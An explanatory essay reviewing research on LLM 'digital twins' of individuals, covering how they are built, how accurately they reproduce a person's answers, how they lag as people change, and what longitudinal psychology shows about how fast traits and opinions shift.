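# Can a model trained on someone's past outputs stand in for their future judgment?

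## What a model of one person is, and what it might be asked to predict

A language model can use a record of one person's past outputs, such as interviews, survey answers, messages or decisions, to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers call such a model a digital twin, or twin for short. The principal is the person whose judgment the twin has to supply. Survey researchers build twins to stand in for respondents, consultants rent out twins of themselves, and some people have proposed using a twin as a delegate, which votes or states positions on the principal's behalf. In all of these uses, the record stops at some date, and the principal's views may change after it.

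Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, has such a twin. The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that he began by building a writing assistant with Anthropic's model Claude and giving it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He called it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He liked how well it captured his thinking and writing, and opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can talk a matter through with it before they bring it to him.

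An employee who does that presumably wants to know what Allaire would say this week, but the agent has only what Allaire said up to the day someone last added to the collection. Usually the two will agree. When they don't, the employee will have trouble noticing, because the agent answers in the same voice either way. Other projects build in a much wider gap between the record and the present. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), a different printing of the same article, the start-up Sensay plans to make AI versions of departing employees and keep them as consultants of a sort, even though each employee's working record ends on their last day in the job.

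### Three ways to build a twin

The simplest method is to put the person's record into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a model each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. Allaire's agent may well work this way too. Anthropic's *What are skills?* defines a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that Claude loads for particular tasks, and if Allaire used the word in that sense, nobody retrained the model.

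A prompt can include dates, and a builder can append later evidence. The old evidence stays in the prompt, so the model has to infer which statements still hold. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who had each talked with an assistant for six months. During that time, a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, changed a few of the user's preferences. The user mentioned the event but did not state the new preferences. The model then had to pick, from five replies, the one that suited the user now.

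All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than evenly spread mistakes would produce. The average excess was small (29.2% of wrong answers, against an expected 25%) and the users were artificial, so this is only evidence of a lean toward the old view. A follow-up is more informative. It found that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, could use a stated change in preference but mostly failed to infer one. They did no better when they read only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

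Giving a model the date seems, on its own, to have little effect on accuracy. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from a dataset that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied whether the prompt gave the date, the state of the pandemic or the events of the time. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less, although the models usually recognised the dates. The fourth became less accurate when the prompt included a past date or fictional events.

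If a record is too long for the prompt, or too expensive to send with every question, the builder can use retrieval, in which software cuts the record into pieces, scores each piece by how closely it resembles the question, and gives the model only the best matches. These scores don't account for when something was said, so if someone has said two different things on one subject, the search can return the outdated one. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured how often this happens with facts that had really changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On 468 test questions, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

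Re-sorting the top two matches by date put the current statement first in 92.5% of cases, but the old statement nearly always remained among the top five. One of the two models Murshed tested answered worse from the re-sorted results than from the original ones. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), sorting the entire record by date cut stale answers from 36% to under 1%, but the model attempted only 72 of 130 questions, probably because recent statements about other things had displaced the relevant one.

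Those experiments concern facts that someone wrote down, but a change of mind may leave no text that resembles the question. In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues checked how often a keyword search found the conversation about the life event that had changed the preference. The search found it for 18.5% of questions, and a random draw of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

The remaining method, fine-tuning, changes the model's weights by training it further on the principal's own answers until its outputs resemble them. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) compared this with prompting on interviews of public figures, using the oldest 80% of each person's transcripts to build the twin and the newest 20% to test it. The fine-tuning experiment covered 100 people and used a small model with 8 billion weights. Training on each person's record matched their personality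 more closely than putting 100 past answers in the prompt (77.8% against 74.8%), but it produced more answers that contradicted known facts about them (16.6% against 13.8%). The paper concludes that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates and not what they know. That seems slightly too strong, since the fine-tuned twins also did better on multiple-choice questions of fact (79.0% against 75.4%), and a larger model might retain more.

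Fine-tuning seems to be the most awkward of the three approaches for handling change over time. The model can learn when someone held an opinion only if the training text includes the date. There is no obvious single place in the weights where a builder could delete an old opinion, and adding later evidence requires more training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training-based methods need a lot of data from each user and may overfit to that user's patterns.

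(The word "fine-tuned" can also mislead. Park and colleagues report results for a fine-tuned model, but they trained it on other participants' answers to the questions they wanted to predict. The principal's own record still went into the prompt.)

### Style and decisions, individuals and populations

Allaire praised his agent for capturing how he thinks and how he writes, which are separate achievements. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides the imitation of a person in roughly this way, with opinions, memory and reasoning on one side and vocabulary, tone and sentence structure on the other. The models tested did best on vocabulary and consistency of opinion and worst on tone and memory, so each side included a strength and a weakness. A twin could match its principal's writing style and still reject an applicant the principal would have hired.

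They formally define the task as finding the response r that maximises P(r | H, s, θ), where H is the person's history, s is the new message or situation, and θ stands for the characteristics that the history reveals. The formula has no term for time, so if the same model is given the same H and s in five years, it will produce the same distribution of answers, whatever has happened to the principal in between.

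A twin also has to be right about one person, which is harder than being right about a group overall. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, point out that researchers can combine individual twins to represent any group but can't split a model of a group into its members. Combined twins can match a group's overall results even when they predict individuals poorly. Suppose that 60 of 100 managers would reject a certain applicant. A hundred twins that each have a 60% chance of rejecting the applicant, regardless of whom they represent, would closely reproduce the split, but on average they would match their own managers only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where average error could be low even when the predictions stayed near the population average and hardly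 depended on the individual.

Change over time widens the difference. If ten of those managers drop a requirement in the same year that ten others adopt it, the split stays at 60 to 40, so a model of the population needs no update. But the twins of those twenty managers are out of date.

### A manager who changes their mind

Suppose a manager ruled on 400 job applications between 2021 and 2024 and rejected nearly everyone without a university degree. The firm trains a twin on those rulings. In 2025 the manager works closely with two colleagues who never went to university, and comes to think the degree rule was a mistake. Late in 2026 someone applies with no degree and six years of good work in the field. The answer the twin should give depends on which of four things the firm wants to know.

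| Target | What the firm is asking | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Past verdict | What would the manager have decided in the years of the record? | Reject |
| Current judgment | What would the manager decide today? | Offer a three-month trial |
| Later judgment | What will the manager decide in 2028? | Hire outright |
| Considered judgment | What would the manager decide after fuller information and reflection? | Set all applicants a work test and go by the result |

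Today the manager no longer trusts the degree rule but doesn't yet trust the alternative, which is why they choose a trial. By 2028 several such trials have gone well, and the manager is no longer cautious. The considered answer is different again because, in this example, the firm's own files show that neither degrees nor years of experience predicted who did well. The manager would see that if they had the files and a free month to study them, but they have never had either. A twin that still answers "reject" in 2026 has a lag, a gap between the position the manager now holds and the position the twin attributes to them.

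People easily confuse later judgment with considered judgment because they like to think they grow wiser. If the first trial had ended in a quarrel, the manager might be rejecting applicants without degrees again by 2028 out of irritation, even though the manager would not endorse this on reflection. The twin stuck in 2024 would then predict the manager's 2028 decisions correctly without having followed any of the changes in between.

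Testing is straightforward for some of these targets and close to impossible for others. To check the past verdict, the firm can keep some of the old rulings out of the training data and see whether the twin reproduces them. To check the current judgment it can ask the manager. The later judgment requires waiting. Nobody can observe the considered judgment directly, so the best available check is to give the manager the files and some time, and to treat what comes out as an approximation. (Which target ought to count is a further question, and partly an ethical one.)

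Predicting this manager's rulings in 2028 also requires a rule for how the manager revises opinions, which a list of rulings may not contain. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) calls such a rule "update dynamics" and treats it as a component of a person separate from dispositions and memory. In Brunet's scheme, a person's internal state and present situation together produce behaviour, and a second process uses the state, the situation and any events to produce the next state. Copying the state therefore reproduces the person only as of one day.

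Brunet concludes from this that the best clone would diverge from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself". Brunet considers it a category error to compare a clone with what the person actually did six months later, because the person could have acted in several ways and the fair test is whether the clone acted in one of them. That is reasonable if the clone and the person have lived through different events, but it is less persuasive for the firm. The manager of 2028 will make one decision about one applicant, and a twin that has learned of the same events should predict that decision correctly more often than a frozen one.

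### Why a twin and its principal disagree

Suppose the twin rejects the applicant and the manager, on the same morning, offers the trial. There are three possible explanations. The manager may have changed their mind about degrees, which is the only one of the three that produces lag. The twin may have learned the wrong rule from the 400 rulings. If most applicants without degrees also had gaps in their work history, the manager may have been reacting to the gaps from the start. Or the manager may be inconsistent, and would have rejected the same file on a busier afternoon.

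Three comparisons help to separate these. Testing the twin on old rulings it never saw shows how well it modelled the manager in the first place. Having the manager judge the same files twice, a couple of weeks apart, shows the inconsistency. Repeating this after some years shows inconsistency and change together. Park and colleagues retested participants after two weeks and found that they repeated roughly four survey answers in five. Even that short interval does not isolate noise, since the researchers list measurement error, respondents' uncertainty and drift in the thing measured as possible reasons for the mismatches.

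An invented example shows why the retest is worth the effort. Suppose the manager agrees with their own earlier yes-or-no rulings on 85 files out of 100 after two weeks, and on 70 after two years. If the disagreements after two weeks are noise, and the noise is the same for every file, two rulings agree 85% of the time where the manager's underlying view has held and 15% of the time where it has flipped. If c is the share of files on which the view has flipped, then 0.85(1 − c) + 0.15c = 0.70, which gives c of about 0.21, or roughly 21 files. That is fewer than the 30 files on which the rulings differ after two years, because about 15 would have come out differently anyway. It is more than the 15 left after subtracting those, because a manager who has switched sides on a file may slip and give the old answer.

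Without retesting the person, researchers can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the twin's error or from a change in the person's views. In *InterviewSim*, Li and colleagues scored twins against each person's newest interviews, so an answer could count as a contradiction even if the twin had faithfully repeated a view the person had since revised.

Each cause also needs a different fix. If the twin modeled the manager wrongly, the firm needs a richer record that includes the reasons behind the old rulings. If the manager has changed, the firm needs rulings from 2026, and adding more material from 2022 could make the twin less accurate. If the manager is inconsistent, the firm can fix little, because the manager has no settled answer on those files for a twin to match, though a twin could give odds instead of a single verdict.

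## How well models reproduce a person's answers from the same period

To tell whether a twin has fallen behind the person it models, we need to know how well it matched them when it was new. Two large studies have measured this. In one, twins given long interviews and surveys were far more accurate than twins given a few demographic facts. In the other, adding about 500 answers per person made almost no difference to accuracy. Both results are probably right. The studies differ mainly in how relevant the record was to the questions and in how the researchers scored the answers.

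### The Stanford study

After the two-hour interviews, Park and colleagues had their 1,052 participants answer the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that covers religion, family, work, politics and confidence in institutions. The participants also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. The retest two weeks later covered everything except the interview. The first version of the study, from 2024, used the model GPT-4o. The figures below come from the 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, though they collected the data before that.)

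The researchers never showed a twin the answer it had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, and kept the other 150. A twin scored only if it picked the same option as the participant.

For comparison, predicting the most popular answer to each question for everyone was 59.3% accurate (the most-common-answer baseline). Participants gave the same answer both times on 79.5% of questions (test-retest agreement).

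| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance from 59.3% to 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

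The demographic twins, which were given a person's age, gender, race, party and ideology, hardly beat the baseline, and twins given a short self-description did no better (59.7%). Twins given only survey answers did about as well as those given the interview (69.3%). Using both worked better than using either alone, so the survey and interview seem to contain partly different information.

Given only demographics, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so nearly all of its advantage came from the personal records. But it trains on other people's answers to the same questions, so it is no use to a principal facing a question nobody else has answered. The more relevant figure for that principal is 72.8%.

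### Normalised accuracy

The third column of the table is roughly what Park and colleagues call normalised accuracy, or the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest agreement. They calculate it for each person and then average, so some of their values differ by a point from those in the table. For the twin with interview and survey, 72.8 / 79.5 gives about 92%.

Normalised accuracy, which divides raw accuracy by the retest figure, makes the twin sound closer to the person than it is, because even crude methods score well above zero. Always choosing the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the individual, and random guessing, which gets 35% of the questions right, scores 44%. It is more informative to measure the twin's gain over the most common answer. The twin gained 13.5 points (72.8 − 59.3) of the 20.2 that separate the most common answer from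 the retest (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%. The 2026 revision reports raw accuracy next to the retest figure in its main text and leaves the normalised values to the supplement, which seems like the right choice.

The raw accuracy means that the twin would match about 109 of a principal's 150 answers and get 41 wrong. For comparison, principals who took the survey again would change about 31 of their own answers. The 92% compares the twin's error with the principal's own inconsistency, but it is little evidence of whether the twin knows the principal. The 67% is better evidence, since it measures how much the twin captured that popular opinion misses. The principal can't tell from any of these figures which 41 answers are wrong.

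Even the 67% is probably too high, because a model could score above the retest figure. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, independently each time. Two of their answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals the retest figure of 0.795 when p is about 0.88. A model that always gave the usual answer would therefore be right about 88% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real survey questions often have more than two options and people may remember what they said two weeks earlier.

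Twins also answer more consistently than the people they model. When the researchers ran the combined twins of 200 participants twice, the two runs agreed on 95% of survey answers, while the participants agreed with themselves on 80%. Getting the same reply from a twin twice is therefore no evidence that the reply is right.

### Facts, traits and money

The interviews helped most with facts. Park and colleagues had a model read 200 transcripts and label which survey answers each one gave away. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. They stated or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. Someone who mentions having been on disability for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work. Predicting a person's view on the death penalty from their remark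 that they are "very liberal or progressive" is less certain, and close to guessing from a stereotype.

Even on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, the interview twins were still about 5 points ahead of the demographic ones. But a fair part of the overall gain comes from things the principal had more or less said, so someone who wants a twin for its judgment should discount the headline figure somewhat.

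The personality questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation between twin and participant was 0.73 for twins based on demographics, 0.83 for those based on the interview, and 0.86 for those based on both the interview and the survey, compared with 0.95 for the participants' retest. But the researchers computed these correlations within each person, by comparing the twin's five scores with the participant's five. This mainly tests whether the twin has the right traits high and the right ones low, and many people share a similar pattern. Comparing scores across people, one trait at a time, tests whether the twins of more extraverted people, for example, also score higher on extraversion. By that measure, the correlation was 0.56 for the interview twins and 0.86 for the retest.

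The combined twins also made smaller errors than the demographic twins. On a five-point scale, the combined twins missed by 0.47 points and the demographic twins by 0.65, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The participants' own retest answers differed from their original answers by 0.30.

The personal record didn't help on the economic games, in which participants decide, for example, how much of $5 to give to a stranger or how much to pay into a pot that the group will share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined twins missed by 0.29, the demographic twins by 0.27 and the average choice by 0.28, while participants' retest choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Within each game, the twins' choices correlated only 0.11 with their principals' (0.44 for the retest). The combined twins also stayed closer than people did to what would maximise their own earnings,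 paying 56% of their money into the shared pot where people paid 74%.

A likely reason is that the interviews contain almost nothing on the subject. No interviewee said how they would play, and the labelling model found evidence to support a guess in about one case in twenty.

### The Columbia study

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging results. The researchers built digital twins of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 further studies with some of these people and put the same questions to the twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Some of the studies were new or unpublished, so their results could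 not have been in the model's training data.

The scoring was more lenient than Stanford's. For each answer, the researchers divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1, so a twin that answers 5 when the person answered 6 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also computed the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is high if the people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers.

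| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | – |

(The correlation in the third row is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.)

Normalised accuracy divides a twin's score by the panel's retest score. Twins given the full record scored 0.748, and the same panel's retest score, on other questions, was 0.817. That gives a normalised accuracy of 92%, the same as for the best prompted twins at Stanford. But twins given no personal information scored 0.734, which is 90%. The full record therefore closed about 17% of the gap between the uninformed twins and the retest (0.014 out of 0.083).

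The record improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but the full record puts the two people in the right order. A similar pattern appeared on one real outcome, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins like these could help someone identify which customers are keener on a product, but a correct ranking against strangers is of little use to a principal who wants their own answer.

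Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins stay too close to the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the answers of a twin given a person's full record were on average closer to those of a twin given no information about the person (a gap of 0.175) than to the person's own (0.252). They were closer still to those of a twin given only demographics (0.132), which Peng and colleagues call stereotyping. Representation bias is the twins' higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

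The other two, ideological bias and hyper-rationality, concern the content of the answers. The researchers report ideological bias in that twins expressed more trust in people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their principals did. They report hyper-rationality in that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. Twins also showed no default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a newly designed experiment, although they showed a strong one in a classic experiment that the model's training data probably described.

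There is no evidence here that a twin that knows more than its principal comes closer to the principal's considered judgment. The extra knowledge comes with the model's own leanings, and the principal has reflected on neither.

The study later appeared in *Science Advances*. The news release on Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, says that twins perform more like generic personas than like the people behind them, which fits the twins in this study but not all twins. Park and colleagues ran the same comparison on 200 of their participants. The demographic twins agreed more with an uninformed model (75%) than with the person (61%), but the twins given interview and survey data agreed more with the person (73% against 64%). The answers from these twins still varied less than people's, and they still played the games more rationally than people did.

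The gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 points when the model was given demographics to 2.7 when it was given the full record. The groups predicted least accurately also changed their own answers most over two weeks, so some of the apparent bias against a group may be due to inconsistency in its members' answers.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model probably matters least. In Stanford's tests, the interview and survey gave accuracy 12 points higher than demographics did, both with the older GPT-4o and with Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and none of the other models they tried (GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro) gave better results overall. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

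The use of surveys rather than interviews also explains little of the difference between the Columbia and Stanford results. Columbia's digital twins were built from surveys alone, but at Stanford, models built from surveys alone did as well as those built from interviews.

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between the Stanford and Columbia results. Giving partial credit for near misses favors middling answers. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale, a model that always picks the midpoint scores an average of 0.75 out of 1. Exact matching favors a middling answer only when it is also the most common one. The published correlations aren't comparable either, because Stanford's headline figures are calculated within each person and Columbia's across people.

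The largest difference, though, seems to be how closely the record related to the questions. At Stanford, a twin predicting one survey answer could see the person's other answers to that survey. When predicting a view on premarital sex, for example, it could use the person's answer about sex between teenagers. At Columbia, the twin had to predict someone's reaction to a particular article from their results on personality scales and reasoning tests.

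Both teams ran a check that helps show whether errors come from the model or from the personal records it was given. They trained a conventional prediction program on those records together with other people's answers to the target question. In Columbia's data, the program's correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. Either the records contained little information relevant to those questions, or people answered them inconsistently. The researchers did not retest the 164 outcomes, so it is hard to say which. In Stanford's data, the same kind of program reached 72.6%, almost exactly the accuracy of the combined twins.

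Measured against programs trained on many people's answers, the language models did about equally well in both studies, though they worked from very different material. At Columbia, the twins' correlation equalled that of a program trained on about 180 people's answers to the question. At Stanford, a program trained on 200 people reached 69.8%, about the same as an interview twin.

A third dataset supports the same conclusion. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, which recorded more than 900 answers per person in 2023, and tested the twins on 183 survey questions they had held back. Among 60 combinations of model and method, the best accuracy was 78.8% on a measure like Columbia's, only about four points above Columbia's result. The best correlation was 0.590, three times Columbia's. So a principal can't rely on a published study for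 a twin's accuracy and would have to test the twin on the kind of question they want it to answer.

### Typical answers for unusual people

When a record contains little information about a question, the safest guess is close to what most people would say. If a feature of the record correlates 0.2 with the answer, and a person is two standard deviations from the average on that feature, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is only 0.4 standard deviations from the average answer. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be 1.2. A twin that drifts toward typical answers may therefore be guessing sensibly, but it gives the guess in the principal's voice, as though it were the principal's view.

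Average error can hide large errors for people who differ from the rest of a group. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* used the Facebook posts of 125 people to test how well models could reproduce their answers to personality questionnaires. On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of the users scored high on openness, with a median of 4.25, so a model that predicts fairly high openness for everyone will do well on average despite large errors for the least open users.

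Two of the models, Gemma and Llama, did slightly better than that on openness without reading any posts, with an error of 0.47. GPT-4 did benefit from the posts, since its error without them was 0.58. All of these models are old or small by current standards, and the posts averaged fewer than 900 words per person, so the size of the effect may be different for a current model given a long interview. The same method of checking still applies to current models. A principal with unusual views should ask how the twin does on the questions where they disagree with the majority, because an average over all questions will mostly reflect the ones where they agree with it.

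This also makes it harder to tell whether a twin follows its principal over time. A twin that gives the typical answer never reproduced the principal's past views, so it isn't stuck in them. If the principal later moves toward the majority view, the twin's accuracy will rise, and it may look as if the twin had changed with the principal.

### Stakes, new situations and time

Almost every answer in these studies had no consequences for the person giving it. The main exception is Stanford's games, which paid a bonus of at most $10, and there the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves, but not how they then behave when money or reputation is involved. It is unknown whether the same holds for a hiring decision or an operation. People may think harder about such choices and be more consistent,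 which would make them easier to predict, but they may also weigh things that never come up in a survey.

The questions also came with fixed options written by someone else. The manager in the earlier example offered the applicant a three-month trial, which a twin limited to "hire" or "reject" could not have predicted.

Park and colleagues tested how twins react to changed circumstances by giving participants and their twins five experiments, each of which altered one detail of a situation, such as whether a nursing home employee had mixed up patients' medicines on purpose. The combined twins' answers usually shifted in the same direction as people's, but the median effect was 4.9 times too large. Over a third of the excess arose because the twins' answers varied too little, which inflates this measure of effect size, and five experiments is a small sample. Even so, a twin told about a new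 fact may well react more strongly than the person it models would.

These results barely test the effect of time, because the Stanford twins predicted answers that participants gave in the same round of the study as the interview. When scored against answers from two weeks later, the combined twins' score fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, the interview twins' from 69.4% to 68.5%, and the demographic twins' by only 0.1 points. The most likely explanation is that survey answers from one sitting share some of that day's mood and carelessness, which the twin picks up along with the person's views. Few people will have changed their attitudes in two weeks, so this drop can't be extrapolated to a year or a decade. Measuring the drop over those periods requires tests against answers given years later.

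## How much people's traits, values and opinions change

How soon a twin goes out of date depends on how fast its principal changes and which of the principal's judgments it has to supply. Psychologists have tracked the same people's personality traits for decades, and sociologists have tracked the same people's political and social opinions, mostly over shorter periods. Some researchers conclude that adults hardly change, and others that they change a good deal. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers measure change in different ways.

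### Group averages and individual movement

Suppose four managers rate, from 0 to 10, how much a university degree matters in a job applicant, and rate it again five years later. Here are two possible outcomes.

| Manager | First rating | Later, if everyone rises | Later, if pairs swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |
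| Correlation with first rating | – | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Mean-level change is the rise or fall in a group's average score. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their position relative to others, which researchers usually express as the correlation between people's scores at two times. If everyone's score rises by two points, mean-level change is two points and rank-order stability is perfect. If four people have evenly spaced scores, and the top two swap scores and so do the bottom two, mean-level change is zero and the correlation is 0.6.

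In both cases every manager has moved by two points, so a twin frozen at the first rating is two points out for all four. Calculating this error takes both statistics. If the spread of scores stays the same, the average squared change per person is the squared change in the mean plus 2 × variance × (1 − correlation). The variance here is 5, so the swap gives an average squared change of 2 × 5 × 0.4 = 4, or a typical change of two points.

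### Separating change from noise

Real ratings also contain errors, because people misread questions or choose between two neighbouring options on a whim. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not this kind of error. If reliability is the same on both occasions and the errors are unrelated, then

observed retest correlation = reliability × stability

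where stability is the correlation between people's true positions. Random errors widen the spread of scores without making the two sets any more alike, so they shrink the correlation in proportion.

Suppose people's scores on a questionnaire correlate 0.76 when they repeat it after two weeks. Few will have changed in that time, so stability is close to 1 and reliability is about 0.76. If the scores correlate 0.55 after ten years (an invented figure), stability over the decade is 0.55 / 0.76, or about 0.72. Someone who ignored measurement error would think people's rankings had changed much more than they had.

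The result depends on the accuracy of the short-interval correlation. If people repeat answers they remember, the two-week correlation overstates reliability, and dividing by it makes people look less stable than they are. The short-interval correlation also has to come from the same questionnaire as the long-interval one. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to 12 years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80. Dividing 0.80 by 0.76 would give a stability above 1, which is impossible, so either their questionnaire had a reliability above 0.76 or they had already corrected for error.

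If people change at a constant rate, their stability over several years is the yearly stability raised to the power of the number of years. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack has discussed two estimates of yearly personality stability on his blog, Replication Index. In *Personality Over Time* (2021), he derives 0.96 from Crook's early retest data, which came from small samples. In *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), he reports 0.98 from a meta-analysis by Conley in which questionnaire reliability ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The table shows the stability each estimate implies, and the stability a researcher would observe with a reliability of 0.76.

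| Interval | Stability at 0.96 a year | Observed correlation | Stability at 0.98 a year | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10 years | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 30 years | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

After one year it would be very hard to tell the two rates apart, but after thirty they describe quite different lives. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, put the observed correlation at 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years and cite one study that found about 0.2 over thirty years or more. Both figures fit the faster rate somewhat better. (The rate may not be constant, though, as Schimmack notes.)

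### Personality traits

Personality traits also become more stable with age. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, compiled 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies. Over an interval of 6.7 years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

In *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), Bleidorn and others later combined the studies published since 2005. Across 178,503 people, they again found that rank-order stability rises early in life, but they saw little sign of a rise after age 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, using panels of 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans, reports that stability declines after age 50, clearly in Australia and less clearly in Germany. So researchers still disagree about the second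 half of life, but they agree that traits are least settled early on. A twin of a 19-year-old student will probably go out of date sooner than a twin of a 45-year-old colleague.

Average trait levels change slowly. *Personality Stability and Change* also covers these changes, in 242,542 people. Young people become more mature on average. The total change over a lifetime is slightly smaller than earlier estimates, except in emotional stability, which rises more than those estimates.

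Graham, Weston and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectories of Big Five Personality Traits*, fitted the same statistical model to 16 long-running studies with over 60,000 participants, most of them middle-aged or older. Extraversion and openness each fell by 0.09 standard deviations per decade, and conscientiousness fell by 0.05. Neuroticism fell by 0.05 and agreeableness rose by 0.02, but neither change was statistically significant by the researchers' strict standard. A fall of 0.09 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, which is too little to make a model trained on their past outputs noticeably worse.

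Individuals move much further than the average does. With the stability of 0.72 from the invented example and a mean change of 0.09, the formula for individual change gives about 0.75 standard deviations over ten years, or eight times the shift in the average. A person who started at the median and rose by that much would end up at the 77th percentile. Graham and colleagues found real differences in people's rates of change in most of the studies for four of the five traits, and in about half for agreeableness. The builder of a twin who knows that a principal has turned 50 can therefore infer very little about which way that principal has moved.

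Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, put the emphasis on change. They combined eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants, and estimated how averages differ between ages 15 and 90. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. Life satisfaction fell by 0.51 and self-esteem rose by 0.22, so traits changed about as much as things that people regard as more changeable. (In a survey of 887 Americans, respondents rated the five traits as changing less than nearly everything else on a list of 25 characteristics.)

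These results don't really conflict with the older ones. Even the fall in extraversion, spread over 75 years, is about 0.10 per decade, almost the same as in the 16 studies. Wright and colleagues also add up the yearly changes regardless of direction, which gives conscientiousness a total of 1.91 standard deviations. That total is harder to interpret, because random errors in the yearly averages add up instead of canceling out.

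### Ageing or history

In Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Schimmack argues that ageing explains little or none of this. Between two waves of a panel, everyone ages by the same number of years and lives through the same events, so a change in the average could be an effect of age or of the times (a period effect). In a German panel that measured personality in 2005, 2009 and 2013, people of all ages moved in the same direction by similar amounts, typically 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The youngest and oldest generations differed more in openness, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Schimmack concludes that the generations differ, that the way Germans answer such questions shifted over those eight years, and that the panel gives no evidence that ageing changes personality.

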